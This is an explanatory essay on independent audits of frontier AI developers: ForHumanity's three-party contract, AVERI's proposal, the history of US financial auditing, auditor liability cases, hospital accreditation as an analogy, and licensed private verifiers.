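# Independent audits of AI developers: who audits, on whose behalf, and how repeated audits would work

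## What an independent audit is and where the proposal came from

An independent audit of an AI developer is a systematic examination of the company's systems, records and practices by a qualified outsider with no stake in the result and no other business with the company. The auditor reaches a conclusion that people who never see the evidence can rely on. Publicly traded companies have long had outsiders audit their accounts. Since 2017, a small number of non-profits and researchers have argued that AI developers should undergo similar audits repeatedly, under rules the developers do not control.

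The argument for independent audits starts with claims that outsiders cannot check. A developer may state that its models refuse to help with cyberattacks, or that thieves could not copy them, but the evidence is held inside the company. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) doubt that publishing more of it would be enough. Much of it is secret for good reason, since a full description of a safeguard also helps people who want to break it, and interpreting what was published would take an expert. Published test scores seldom include the exact test conditions, or show whether the company softened or withheld a bad result. Developers also use some models only internally, and outsiders can learn little about those by testing the public products.

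The company also can't settle the matter by vouching for itself, because it is deciding whether a model is safe to release while competing to release it. Brundage and colleagues describe safety teams under pressure to narrow their checks or sign off early.

In an independent audit, the developer (the "auditee") makes claims and holds the evidence. A third party, the auditor, sees the evidence in confidence and reaches a conclusion. The public then acts on that conclusion. Here the public includes users, agencies deciding whether to buy a system, insurers, investors and legislators. They have to trust the auditor instead of the developer, and if the rules work, the auditor gains nothing if the developer passes.

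### What an auditor does that others do not

Several neighbouring kinds of work get confused with an audit. Suppose a developer announces: "we test every model before release."

An evaluation measures something, such as how many of a set of hacking tasks a developer's newest model completes. The result is useful information about that one model, but it does little to verify the announcement, because it doesn't show whether the company tested the previous model or last week's update.

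Verification means checking whether a particular claim is true. A verifier would ask for a list of every release and the dated test records, then look for releases without a matching test. The hard part is getting a complete list, since a developer could pass by leaving a model off it. Brundage and colleagues call this the completeness problem. The wording of the claim matters too. If "release" means release to the public, the announcement doesn't cover a model that only the company's own engineers use, so it can be true even if the company's most capable system is untested.

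An audit can use both kinds of work, and it also needs a standard to judge by. Brundage and colleagues define an audit as a systematic, evidence-based process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims, to provide assurance that the stated information is accurate, that the organisation meets the applicable standards, or both. So the auditor would check that the tests happened and then compare them with written criteria, looking at whether they covered the listed risks, whether they finished early enough for a bad result to stop the release, and whether anybody had the authority to stop it. The auditor also has to state the assurance level, which is how much confidence the conclusion deserves. An auditor who spent months with the company's staff and logs can provide more assurance than one who spent a week reading documents the company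 picked.

Certification is the formal statement, valid for a set time, that the auditee met the criteria. ForHumanity, the non-profit that has campaigned longest for these audits, sets out the rules for firms that certify under its scheme in its *Audit Manual for Independent Audit of AI Systems* (2023). The manual allows two results, compliant and non-compliant. A customer who sees the certificate learns that the developer met the criteria, but has to read them to find out what they require.

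A consultant may go through the same test records as an auditor and use the same criteria, but the two work for different parties. In ForHumanity's scheme, a consultant, or pre-audit adviser, signs a two-party contract with the developer, works in private, gives advice throughout and is not liable if the developer later fails. An auditor works under what ForHumanity calls a three-party contract, with the developer but on behalf of the public. The auditor gives the company no feedback during the audit and is liable for a false statement of compliance. A firm may do both kinds of work, but never for the same client. For the announcement about testing, the adviser would help the developer fix its procedures until the sentence was true, and a different firm would then decide whether it was.

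### The financial model, and what happened in 1973

The proposal copies the way the United States oversees company accounts. Companies report their revenue and debts under common rules called generally accepted accounting principles (GAAP), and an outside auditor checks the accounts against those rules. A regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), requires listed companies to follow the rules and hire the auditor. The common rules give the auditor a firm standard to check against, and the requirement prevents a company with something to hide from declining the audit.

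ForHumanity's writers date this system to 1973. Carrier (2019), in *Implementing Guidelines for Governance, Oversight of AI, and Automation*, wrote that the major accounting firms jointly formed the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB) that year, that GAAP was the result, and that the SEC eventually made it mandatory. *Governing AI Safety through Independent Audits*, a 2021 article Carrier co-wrote with Falco, Shneiderman and others, also dates GAAP to 1973 but says the SEC required public companies to adopt it in less than 18 months.

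The Securities Act of 1933 required audited accounts in the prospectus when a company sold new shares, and the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 required them in annual reports and created the SEC. The New York Stock Exchange had already been asking newly listing companies for yearly independent audits since April 1932, according to *The Securities Acts and Independent Auditors* (Wiesen 1978), which was written more than forty years later. The accountants' institute and the exchange brought the phrase "accepted principles of accounting" into use in a joint document in 1934. By 1938 the SEC presumed that accounts were misleading if they relied on practices without "substantial authoritative support".

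In 1973 the accountants' professional institute, which had previously left the writing of accounting rules to its own committees, gave the job to the new FASB. That December the SEC's *Statement of Policy on the Establishment and Improvement of Accounting Principles* (1973) recognised the board's standards as having the authoritative support that the 1938 policy required. The SEC presented this as continuing its practice of looking to the profession for leadership, and it kept the earlier committees' rules in force until the board replaced them. The SEC (2003) later described 1973 as the year in which it formally recognised the board's pronouncements as authoritative. The "18 months" claim is therefore partly right, because recognition did come quickly, but the SEC was recognising a new rule-writer within a system that had required audits for four decades.

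American companies took up auditing over decades, mostly before any general federal requirement. This matters for anyone who wants to repeat the achievement, because the 1973 story implies a faster process in a different order, in which experts write good rules, a regulator adopts them, and trust follows within a couple of years. In *Public Company Auditing Around the Securities Exchange Act*, Bourveau, Breuer and colleagues (2021) extracted the auditors' statements from the annual reports of 1,528 American companies up to 1940. Fewer than 30% of the companies had hired an auditor in 1900, and about 80% had by 1933. Bourveau and colleagues estimate that the 1934 mandate raised the rate by at most 8 percentage points. They found that it had no significant effect on the market value of the companies it compelled, or on how easily their shares traded. They caution that some of those companies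 were large, so auditing them may have helped the wider market in ways the study could not isolate.

The record of financial audits suggests that audits can spread without compulsion when companies have their own reasons to want them. A company raising money from strangers has such a reason, because the strangers can refuse to invest. But many of the people whom an AI system could harm are neither its developer's investors nor its customers, so they have nothing to withhold. The financial record is therefore weaker evidence for voluntary AI audits than the 80% figure makes it seem.

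In the 1930s Congress required audits before much of the method for doing them had been worked out, which bears on the common worry that AI audits must wait for settled standards. According to Wiesen, Robert Healy, who helped to administer the new laws, recalled in 1937 that officials had struggled to find a definition of the word "audit". As late as 1939 the profession did not require auditors to inspect a company's inventory, or to write to its debtors to confirm that the debts existed. This history suggests that AI audits could begin soon, but that the early ones may be less reliable.

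Two other decisions from those years return in the AI proposals. A draft of the 1933 act assigned audits to government auditors, but Colonel Carter, a spokesman for the accountants, persuaded a Senate committee to leave them to private firms. When Senator Barkley asked him who audited the auditors, Carter replied, "Our conscience." Congress largely let the profession police itself until 2002, when, after Enron and other scandals, it created a public board to oversee audit firms. The 1933 act also widened the auditor's duty. Previously, as Bourveau and colleagues explain, only the client that had hired an auditor could sue for ordinary negligence, and the act extended that right to outside investors. ForHumanity's three-party contract descends from that change. Its scheme also has a government-approved body checking the auditors, so the system it copies is closer to the American one after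 2002 than to anything that existed in 1973.

### From all automated systems to a few companies

ForHumanity began in 2016 and first wrote about "Independent Audit of AI Systems" in 2017. Carrier published the best-known early statement of the idea in February 2019 on the blog of *Communications of the ACM*, the magazine of the main American computing society. Carrier proposed that ForHumanity collect best practices in ethics, bias, privacy, trust and cybersecurity and turn them into pass-or-fail rules for any company that used AI or automation. Anyone could join the discussion, and the non-profit's board would approve the current rules every quarter. Companies that passed could license a seal called SAFEAI for their packaging, which Carrier hoped shoppers would come to look for. Those that failed would get time to fix the problems before the failure became public.

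The 2021 article in *Nature Machine Intelligence* brought the idea a wider group of backers. Its twenty authors included engineers from NASA, a former chairman of the US National Transportation Safety Board and an employee of the reinsurer Swiss Re. Falco and colleagues wrote about "highly automated systems", which analyse data, reach a decision by algorithm and act on it automatically. Their examples were self-driving cars, medical devices and financial trading. They wanted each such system to undergo a risk assessment before it is used, record its operation as an aircraft's flight recorder does, and comply with the law wherever it runs. Each industry would decide which of its systems needed these measures.

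Both texts treat AI as a component that thousands of organisations build into products, and ForHumanity still does. ForHumanity's *Independent Audit of AI Systems* extends the scheme to all AI and autonomous systems that affect people, but demands less of small firms. *AI Auditing* (Farley and Lansang, 2025), a law-review note, also draws on the comparison with accounting to argue for government-mandated audits by professional auditors.

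Brundage and colleagues published their paper in January 2026, alongside the launch of AVERI, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute. Miles Brundage, who had worked at OpenAI, co-founded AVERI the year before. In *The Launch of AVERI*, he calls it a think tank that wants to make such audits "effective and universal". It plans some pilot audits but does not intend to become a regular auditor. Its donors include current and former employees of frontier AI companies, and the AI Underwriting Company, which has proposed an insurance standard that takes audits into account. No single donor provides most of its money. The paper has authors from more than two dozen organisations, including METR, a non-profit that already reviews developers' safety work and so has some interest in the outcome. Authors other than Brundage do not necessarily agree with every claim.

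AVERI's proposal is far narrower. It covers companies that train frontier AI systems or significantly extend what they can do, which in practice means OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and a few others. Brundage and colleagues define frontier AI as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of capability tests. The proposal excludes firms that only build products on somebody else's model, and most of it does not apply to models whose trained parameters anyone can download. Five years earlier, self-driving cars had been a leading example of what needed an audit. When Brundage and colleagues compare their list of risks with 300 recent AI incidents, they leave out those involving Waymo's self-driving cars, because a system that only drives is not general-purpose.

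Brundage and colleagues defend the narrower scope by arguing that the newest systems are the least understood, and that correcting a fault at the developer corrects it in every product built on its model. They also want the auditor to examine the whole company, including its security, its internal use of models and how it makes safety decisions, whereas ForHumanity certifies a particular system, whose boundaries the company and the auditor set by contract.

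Keeping the list of auditees short makes the job more manageable, but it leaves out the hospitals and banks whose automated decisions worried the earlier writers. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that such places will need other checks suited to their own risks. They add that an audit of a company building on a frontier model would be fully credible only if somebody had audited the underlying model.

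## On whose behalf the auditor works: the case for a non-profit serving the public

However many companies end up on the list, each audit begins with a contract between a developer and an auditor. The people whom the developer's systems might harm do not sign it. A job applicant whom a hiring model wrongly rejects never meets the auditor who passed the model, and cannot dismiss that auditor for careless work. Ryan Carrier, the former hedge-fund manager who founded ForHumanity, argues for putting a non-profit that serves the public at the centre of the system. Carrier has not set the argument out in steps, and leaves the first of them implicit, but it runs roughly as follows:

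1. The people whom an AI system may harm are not parties to the contract between its developer and the auditor.
2. An auditor tends to serve whoever can reward it, and under an ordinary contract that is the developer.
3. The body at the centre of the system should therefore have the public as its only client, and should not profit when a developer passes.

In the 2019 proposal, Carrier wrote that ForHumanity's only client was humanity, and contrasted ForHumanity with credit-rating agencies, which charge the companies they rate. However, ForHumanity also planned to license its seal to companies that passed.

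The weak point is the step from 2 to 3, because the second premise is about auditors and the conclusion is about a different body. *Infrastructure of Trust for AI* (Carrier, 2021) describes a scheme in which ForHumanity, a non-profit, writes the criteria, trains and certifies individual practitioners, and licenses the criteria to qualified firms. Those firms, which can be ordinary businesses, carry out the audits rather than ForHumanity itself. A non-profit that writes the rules has less reason to soften them for money, but an auditor hoping for next year's contract can still apply strict rules leniently.

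The public is also an unusual client, because a client normally gives instructions and can take its business elsewhere. In an essay for Communications of the ACM, Carrier accepts that society can take part in changing the rules but does not control them. Its main power is to stop using the results, at which point, Carrier writes, the whole system fails. That threat is serious, but carrying it out would hurt careful auditors as well as careless ones.

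### A contract with three parties and two signatures

Carrier ties the auditor to the public through a three-party contract. Only the auditor and the developer sign it, but the auditor, unlike an adviser, signs "on behalf of the public or intended users", in the words of the 2021 guide. The contract gives the auditor the power to demand evidence, and the auditor must withhold the certificate if the developer can't prove that it complies. The developer pledges to disclose every system it wants certified and is responsible if it hides one.

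The public and an audit's intended users can be quite different people. BABL AI's *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance*, a post by a commercial audit firm, separates four roles: the party responsible for the system, the evaluator, whoever commissions the work, and the intended user of the result. In a financial audit, the intended user is typically an investor or lender who reads the report before deciding whether to invest or lend. A hospital that checks a certificate before buying diagnostic software is in a similar position, but its patients are not, because they probably don't know the certificate exists.

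The 2021 guide leaves public disclosure to the developer, subject to each jurisdiction's rules. Where the law doesn't require publication, the public might never see the results of an audit done on its behalf.

### Who could sue over a false certificate

The guide makes the auditor liable for "false assertions of compliance" but does not specify who could sue. American courts have argued over that question for most of a century in cases about company accounts, and the California Supreme Court's *Bily v. Arthur Young & Co* (1992) reviews the main cases.

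In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), a lender had made three unsecured loans, $165,000 in all, to a company that went bankrupt. The company's auditors had approved a balance sheet showing a net worth of $1 million when the company was insolvent. The auditors knew the company would show their opinion to people it wanted to do business with, and had supplied 32 numbered copies, but they had never heard of this lender. New York's highest court set aside the jury's negligence verdict against the auditors, though the lender could still sue for fraud. Chief Judge Benjamin Cardozo warned that if auditors were liable to such lenders for negligence, one careless slip could bring "liability in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class".

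Nine years earlier, in *Glanzer v. Shepherd* (1922), the same court had ruled for an outsider. A seller of beans had asked the operator of a public scale to certify the beans' weight to the buyer. The certificate was wrong, and the court held the weigher liable to the buyer because the whole purpose of the certificate was to inform the buyer.

Later courts disagreed about how closely an outsider has to resemble the buyer of the beans. Under New York's test, restated in 1985, the auditor must have known the particular purpose of the report, known who would rely on it, and done something that linked the auditor to that person. New Jersey went furthest the other way in 1983. It allowed claims by anyone who relied on the accounts, if the auditor should have foreseen that the company would give them the accounts for a proper business purpose. Most states took a middle course, in which a careless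 auditor is liable to a limited group it meant to inform, for losses in a kind of transaction it meant to influence.

California chose the middle course in *Bily*, and investors lost a jury award of about $4.3 million as a result. They had put money into Osborne Computer, an early maker of portable computers, after Arthur Young approved accounts showing a profit of $69,000. The investors' expert put the true figure at a loss of more than $3 million. One of Arthur Young's senior auditors had found $1.3 million in unrecorded debts and recommended warning Osborne's board about the company's weak controls, but superiors at the firm did not send the warning. The jury found professional negligence, though not fraud or negligent misrepresentation. The California Supreme Court then ruled that an auditor owes no general duty of care to anyone except the client, which removed the basis for the award.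 A Massachusetts ruling that the Berkman Klein Center reproduces likewise refused to protect every foreseeable reader of an inaccurate audit report.

These courts knew that auditors claim to serve the public. The US Supreme Court had written in 1984 that an auditor performs a "public watchdog" function and owes ultimate allegiance to creditors, shareholders and investors. But that case was about whether auditors could keep their working papers confidential. The California court quoted the passage and still ruled against the investors.

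Suppose an auditor carelessly certifies a diagnostic system, a hospital buys it, and the system misses a patient's cancer. In California, the hospital might have a claim if the auditor meant the certificate to influence purchases like this one. In New York, it would also need some dealings with the auditor. The patient never read the certificate, so a claim based on relying on it fails under all three rules. The patient's physical injury may allow a different claim. Courts had largely stopped requiring a contract in such cases before *Ultramares*, and American law sometimes holds a careless inspector liable for bodily harm to a stranger. In *Hanberry v. Hearst* (1969), a California court allowed a woman who had slipped in new shoes to sue the publisher of *Good Housekeeping*, whose seal of approval the shoes carried. But she had seen the seal and trusted it. Someone who loses a job or a loan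 because of a certified system has no bodily injury and usually hasn't relied on a certificate.

ForHumanity's rule on liability therefore needs the backing of a contract or a statute. One of the standard contract clauses ForHumanity supplies to auditors could give affected people a right to enforce the contract, though a court would still have to decide who counted as affected. A statute would give them a firmer right, as the Securities Act of 1933 did for investors. Either route revives Cardozo's worry on a larger scale, because a widely used model could affect hundreds of millions of people. Auditors might refuse the work, charge far more for it, or fail companies that deserved to pass. ForHumanity expects something like that last response when criteria are ambiguous, which is one reason it insists on pass-or-fail rules. A cap on damages, or a regulator that can fine the auditor, would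 limit auditors' exposure, but injured people would receive less.

### Why people might trust a non-profit

If most of the public can't sue, the case depends more on what kind of organisation is at the centre. *The Role of Nonprofit Enterprise* (1980), by the legal scholar Henry Hansmann, makes the best-known economic argument for trusting a non-profit. Buyers can usually compare what sellers offer, agree terms and see whether the seller kept to them. Hansmann called situations where they can't "contract failure". Somebody who pays a charity to feed strangers overseas, for example, has no easy way to learn whether the food arrived. A business in that position could deliver less and let its owners keep the difference. A non-profit may earn a surplus too, but the law forbids it to distribute the surplus to the people who control it, so they gain less by cheating. A buyer can therefore reasonably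 prefer the non-profit, even if it is less efficient.

Audits fit the first half of this theory well. A certificate from a careless auditor looks like one from a careful auditor, and since most audited systems won't cause a disaster in any given year, the careless auditor may keep a clean record for a long time.

The second half of Hansmann's theory fits AI audits less well. His donors choose and pay the charity themselves, so a charity known for honesty attracts more money. In most audit schemes, the developer chooses and pays the auditor, and a developer with something to hide may prefer a lenient one. The theory is therefore a better argument for an audit body that the public funds, or that users choose, than for a non-profit that depends on developers' fees.

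The ban on distributing profits leaves many other motives in place. A non-profit still has to pay salaries, and its managers may want it to grow. Donations can replace fees, but then it matters who the donors are, and some of AVERI's donors are employees of frontier AI companies. An industry can also gain influence over a non-profit by supplying its board members, staff and experts.

### The Joint Commission

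In the United States, a non-profit has long audited hospitals. To take patients under Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for older people, a hospital must satisfy either a state inspection agency or a government-approved private accreditor. The largest accreditor is the Joint Commission, a non-profit that associations of doctors and hospitals founded in 1951. It sets standards, inspects hospitals against them and charges the hospitals a fee. By 2018, about three-quarters of participating hospitals had chosen a private accreditor, and the Joint Commission had about 80% of that market, Healthcare Dive reported. CMS (2026), the federal agency that runs Medicare, describes accreditors in a fact sheet as accepting a "public trust" responsibility, which is close to what Carrier asks of an AI auditor.

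For years CMS checked accreditors by sending state inspectors into a sample of hospitals within 60 days of the accreditor's visit. In fiscal 2015, accreditors failed to report 39% of the serious deficiencies that state inspectors found, according to a congressional letter quoted by HealthExec. Plunkett's *Increased CMS Oversight Puts Pressure on AOs to Spot Problems* gives a figure of 46% for the next year and lists fire safety and infection control among the problems that CMS wanted accreditors to catch. Some of the deficiencies may have arisen between the two visits, and the rates cover all hospital accreditors together. But because the Joint Commission has most of the market, it must account for much of the total.

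Patient outcomes are harder to interpret. A 2018 study in *The BMJ* by Lam and colleagues compared accredited hospitals with state-inspected ones, using records of more than 4.2 million Medicare patients. Death rates within 30 days were a little lower at accredited hospitals, but the difference was not statistically significant by the study's own threshold. Among medical patients, 22.4% of those treated at accredited hospitals were readmitted within 30 days, compared with 23.2% at state-inspected hospitals. Among surgical patients, the readmission rate was slightly higher at accredited hospitals, at 15.9% compared with 15.6%.

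The study suggests that a private non-profit did about as well for patients as a government agency. This is uncertain, because accredited hospitals tend to be larger and richer, and statistical adjustment may not remove all of the difference. The study also provides little evidence on whether inspection works at all, because both groups of hospitals had inspectors.

Defenders of accreditation point to a wider literature. Pellegrini (2019), replying to Lam and colleagues, counted 170 articles with a statistical analysis, of which 135 favoured accreditation or certification and four were unfavourable. His count gives weak studies the same weight as strong ones, and his column appeared on the website of the American College of Surgeons, one of the Joint Commission's founders. A systematic review, *The impact of hospital accreditation on the quality of healthcare*, looked at 24 studies of clinical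 outcomes. Fifteen reported a benefit and five found none, but the favourable comparisons of death rates came from only two schemes, the Joint Commission's and a Danish one. Some of the research also comes from the accreditor, as most of the team behind *Hospital Performance Trends on National Quality Measures* (Schmaltz, Williams and colleagues, 2011) worked for the Joint Commission.

The most telling result may be from *Patient Mortality During Unannounced Accreditation Surveys*, which compared patients admitted to 1,984 hospitals during surprise Joint Commission inspections with patients admitted in the three weeks on either side. About 7.0% of the first group died within 30 days, against 7.2% of the second. Hospitals can't choose sicker or healthier patients for a visit they don't expect, so the inspectors' presence probably caused this small difference, which disappeared after they left.

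None of this isolates the effect of being a non-profit, which would take a comparison with accreditors that have shareholders. *Hospital Accreditation Type and Patient Safety Outcomes* (Kayfes, 2026) comes closest. It compared 946 large hospitals accredited by the Joint Commission with 97 accredited by its rival DNV. The two groups differed significantly on one of 24 measures, deaths from heart failure, where the Joint Commission's hospitals did better. With 24 tests at the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would produce about one such result. DNV is also owned by a Norwegian foundation, so it is a poor stand-in for an ordinary business. DNV has advertised that, by CMS's figures, it missed fewer serious deficiencies than other hospital accreditors in fiscal 2018.

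The clearest evidence against relying on non-profit status is the rules that the government has since had to write. CMS found accreditors selling consulting to the facilities they accredit, often just before an inspection. The Joint Commission has its own consulting affiliate. In June 2026 CMS limited such consulting and barred accreditors' owners, inspectors and other employees from taking any part in the inspection of a facility in which they or their close relatives have an interest. The rule takes effect in June 2027, according to GAO (2026), the congressional watchdog. When CMS proposed the rule in *Medicare Program; Strengthening Oversight of Accrediting Organizations* (2024), it also asked whether it is a conflict of interest for an accreditor's board members to have ties to facilities that it accredits. Board members can have such ties even if nobody owns shares in the accreditor.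 College accreditation has a similar problem, and in 2026 the U.S. Department of Education proposed to stop accreditors from sharing staff, offices or equipment with affiliated trade associations.

### Who speaks for the public

Even a non-profit that nobody has captured has to decide what the public wants, and people disagree. Strict limits on what a model will explain about viruses may prevent an attack, but they also hinder people developing vaccines. ForHumanity's client is humanity, which includes both the people who fear an attack and the biologists frustrated by the limits.

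Anyone who gives contact details and agrees to a code of conduct can join ForHumanity and help draft its audit criteria. In his 2019 plan, Ryan Carrier promised that a newcomer's vote would count as much as anyone else's, and that staff would record dissent and show it to the board, which makes the final decision. By the time of a later interview, Pondering AI's *Auditing AI with Ryan Carrier*, 2,500 people from 98 countries had joined.

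Carrier compares this favourably with the origins of the American accounting board, which came out of a committee of "seven white men appointed by a single man". The comparison is fair but limited, because volunteers select themselves. They need spare time and an interest in audit rules, and some of them will work in the trade. Someone who lost benefits because of an algorithm is less likely to volunteer than a consultant who hopes to sell compliance services. Having members from many countries doesn't fix this, since the members from each country may be much the same sort of people.

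Power within ForHumanity is also concentrated in a small share of its members. Fellows, who are volunteers with an exceptional record of commitment, elect most of the board from their own ranks. In May 2021, 32 of the more than 300 contributors were Fellows. Under ForHumanity's *Code of Conduct*, either the executive director or the board may exclude any person, who can then appeal to the other. In 2021 Carrier was both executive director and chairman of the board, which made the appeal less independent than it looks.

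People who run audit firms can also sit on the board. Carrier's 2021 guide requires the body that writes the criteria to be independent of auditors. In 2024 the Fellows elected Shea Brown, the chief executive of the audit firm BABL AI, to the board, as Werner (2024) announced on the firm's site. The head of an audit firm now helps to approve rules that audit firms may have to apply, although one director doesn't control a board, and somebody who has done AI audits will know which rules work in practice.

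Carrier also proposes deferring to governments, which is a better answer than open membership. Elected bodies can accept or reject the criteria, and ForHumanity has submitted a set based on European data-protection law for official approval. If a government approves the criteria, the public has a say through ordinary politics, with its usual faults. Without that approval, ForHumanity looks for companies to adopt the criteria voluntarily, and they then have only the authority of the volunteers who wrote them.

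A non-profit that writes audit criteria has no shareholders who can demand easier ones to collect larger dividends, which is an advantage when few outsiders can judge the criteria for themselves. But non-profit status does not give an injured person the right to sue, or stop an auditor from advising the company it will inspect. Those protections have to come from legislation or enforceable contracts, and the hospital record suggests that someone outside the non-profit also has to check its work.

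## Who would carry out the audits: public bodies, non-profits or commercial firms

ForHumanity, a non-profit, writes the rules for its audit scheme, and licensed firms do the audits. Other industries divide the work differently. Government inspectors examine aircraft designs, while private firms audit company accounts. AI developers already let a few outsiders look at confidential evidence. One of the best documented of these, METR, is a non-profit funded mainly by donations.

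### The six roles in ForHumanity's scheme

Carrier's 2021 guide divides the work among six parties:

| Party | What it does |
|---|---|
| Rule-writer (ForHumanity) | Writes the audit criteria, licenses them to firms, and trains and certifies individual practitioners |
| Auditor | Sends certified practitioners to check a developer against the criteria, and declares it compliant or non-compliant |
| Pre-audit adviser | Helps a developer prepare, in private, and certifies nothing |
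| Auditee | Maintains internal controls and tells the auditor about every system it wants certified |
| Accreditation service | Checks auditors' competence on the government's behalf, reviews the rule-writer, and lists suspended firms |
| Government | Accepts or rejects the criteria, enforces the law and hears complaints from the public |

Most of the separations prevent people from judging their own work. An auditor that had advised the same developer would have to admit a mistake to fail it. If auditors wrote the criteria, they could favour rules that are cheap to check or that their clients already meet. The Joint Commission both writes criteria for hospitals and audits against them, and the federal government has had to check its results. An accreditation service that also sold audits would have to decide whether to suspend its own staff or its competitors.

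The most dangerous arrangement is for a company to audit itself. Brundage and colleagues cite the Boeing 737 MAX disasters as an example of what can happen when a company certifies too much of its own work and commercial pressure overrides safety concerns.

Separating the rule-writer from the government is harder to justify in this way, because many agencies write the rules they enforce. A better reason is that a specialist body can probably revise the criteria faster than a legislature can, and Carrier expects AI criteria to change much more often than accounting rules. The government still decides whether to accept the criteria.

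ForHumanity both writes the criteria and certifies the people who apply them, so the firms that license its rules also depend on it for qualified staff. This gives it some reason to make the rules complicated enough to require its training. A stricter scheme might separate the two roles. Carrier instead proposes that the accreditation service regularly review both, which works only if the service understands them well enough to object.

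Carrier expects few auditors to master law, ethics and cybersecurity together, so firms would have to assemble teams of specialists. Their knowledge would also go out of date quickly, whereas an accountant trained in the 1970s would still find much of that training useful. Any government or firm that wants to audit AI developers has to find these specialists and keep them up to date.

### When governments do the auditing themselves

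*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) examines who carries out audits in nine existing regimes, eight in the United States and one in the European Union. The regimes cover aircraft, medical software, radio devices, company accounts, financial securities, large online platforms, and the cybersecurity of nuclear plants, power grids and defence contractors. For each regime, the paper records who develops the audit, who collects the evidence and who judges it.

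They then rated each industry low, medium or high on factors including how badly a failure could hurt outsiders, how uncertain the risks are, how much it costs to check a company's claims and how sensitive the evidence is. Governments tended to do more of the auditing themselves where the ratings were high and a few companies dominated the market. In aviation, public bodies are heavily involved at every stage. For radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the security evidence, and the government checks the auditors.

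Stein and colleagues turned this pattern into a three-step test:

1. Decide how critical the audit is. If the possible harm is severe or poorly understood, or if the evidence is sensitive or costly to check, the auditor should be a public body or somebody whom a public body appoints.
2. Ask who has the staff, skills and access to do the work efficiently, or could build them. Private firms have a larger advantage when there are many audits to do.
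3. Choose the kind of auditor whose independence and resources fit the first two answers.

One proposal for advanced AI is to split audits between public bodies and private auditors. Public bodies would help test models directly for the most serious dangers, especially when testers need to see inside the model. Those tests can reveal how to misuse a model for cyberattacks or weapons, so testers may need security clearances. Private auditors could handle governance audits, most security audits and standardised tests of a model's abilities, with a public body overseeing them. Even a slow public body might keep up, because only a few companies build the most capable models.

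Stein and colleagues estimate that public bodies would need hundreds of employees to do this work in a jurisdiction the size of the United States. They scaled the number of government staff in each of the other regimes to the size of the American AI industry, which they put at $25 billion in 2024. The 1,800 people in aviation scale to between 600 and 900, while the figures for medical devices and nuclear cybersecurity scale to 100 to 200 and 1,250 to 2,000. They call these rough approximations, and a range from 100 to 2,000 is too wide to be much help in drawing up a budget. An industry's revenue is also a poor guide to how many audits it needs.

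A deeper limitation, which Stein and colleagues acknowledge, is that they did not measure whether any of the nine regimes works. They assumed that a regime tends to work when its auditors suit the industry's conditions. Governments may inspect dangerous industries themselves because private auditors would do it badly, or because of a political decision after an accident decades ago, and nine cases are too few to tell which explanation is right.

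The ratings also leave open where AI falls on the scale, which runs from 1 to 3. Averaged over all the factors, company accounts score 1.43 and nuclear cybersecurity scores 2.66. Advanced AI scores between 1.7 and 2.86, depending mostly on how dangerous one thinks it is. Somebody who expects modest harm can therefore apply the same test and conclude that private auditors are sufficient, so the test helps people see what they disagree about but doesn't resolve it.

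### The case for private auditors

Brundage and colleagues want audits that are "predominantly private in execution but publicly overseen". Private organisations, both for-profit and non-profit, would carry out the audits. Governments would set minimum requirements for auditors, accredit or supervise them, and punish negligent ones.

Part of their argument is that most governments have trouble hiring and keeping enough specialists and cannot adapt as fast as the models change. This is plausible, but their paper also reports that two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested models before release and found safety problems that the developers then fixed. So governments can hire people who are good enough to do useful tests. It is less clear that they could hire enough of them to examine every frontier developer all year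 round. But a legislature could choose to pay more, and private auditors have to recruit from the same small pool.

Government audits would also concentrate power. Governments will already regulate AI developers and make national-security policy about AI, so if they also did the audits, one institution would control most of the oversight. An official who knows the details of every unreleased model could use them to favour one company or put pressure on another, and the public would have no separate auditor to ask. This seems to me the stronger argument against government audits, though licensing would give a government some influence over private auditors too.

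The danger with private auditors is that the companies they audit will control them. Brundage and colleagues cite the accounting scandals at Enron and Wirecard as examples of what happens when auditors earn most of their revenue from a few large clients. Only a few companies develop frontier AI, so an auditor that specialised in it would depend on a few clients from the start.

Public inspection can also become partly self-certification. An agency that can't check everything may delegate some checks to the company, while the public still believes the government did them. Stein and colleagues place aviation among the regimes with the most government involvement, yet the 737 MAX failures happened there.

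Both proposals would have private firms do the governance audits, with a public body overseeing them. They differ mainly over who should run the most sensitive tests of the models. Where a test depends on classified knowledge about weapons, Stein and colleagues have the better case, since a firm without clearance can't design the test or interpret the result. For other tests and audits, neither paper has evidence that one kind of auditor finds more problems than the other.

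### Licensing competing verifiers

A different proposal, which the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield calls "regulatory markets", would give private organisations more of the regulator's job. As AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* describes it, the government decides what safety outcomes it wants and licenses private regulators to achieve them, and developers must pay one of these regulators for oversight. Dean Ball, a policy writer, has argued for a version that he compares to bank supervision, and the non-profit Fathom has turned it into model legislation. Ball and an employee of Fathom are also among the many co-authors of the AVERI paper.

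American bills call the licensed bodies independent verification organisations. The main federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, would require the largest frontier developers to hire licensed verifiers, which would audit how they manage risk and report to federal overseers. According to PolicyRisk's *HR9925*, a frontier developer would count as large if, over the previous 36 months, its revenue exceeded $50 million and it spent $1 billion or more on developing AI. A higher tier starts at $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending. The bill has three Republican and three Democratic sponsors. It went to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce on 23 July 2026, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists it as pending there. It will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the session ends in early January 2027.

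Connecticut enacted a pilot in spring 2026 that lets its consumer-protection department approve up to five verifiers. A certificate from one of them would help a developer in court but not fully protect it. California's SB 813 would have given certified developers a shield against liability, but it failed in the 2026 session. Virginia has told a state commission to study the idea.

Supporters think competition among verifiers will keep audit methods current. Fathom's chief executive, Andrew Freedman, argues that the technology changes too fast for a legislature to write perfect rules and leave them unchanged. Under the FRONTIER Act, all verifiers would apply the same standard, adequate mitigation of catastrophic risk, but each could improve its own method of checking whether developers meet it.

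AI Frontiers objects that developers would typically choose and pay their verifiers. Verifiers could then compete for customers by being less demanding. Suppose five organisations hold licences. Four want two months to test a new model, and the fifth will accept the developer's own results. The developer saves two months by hiring the fifth, and the other four lose customers until they relax their demands.

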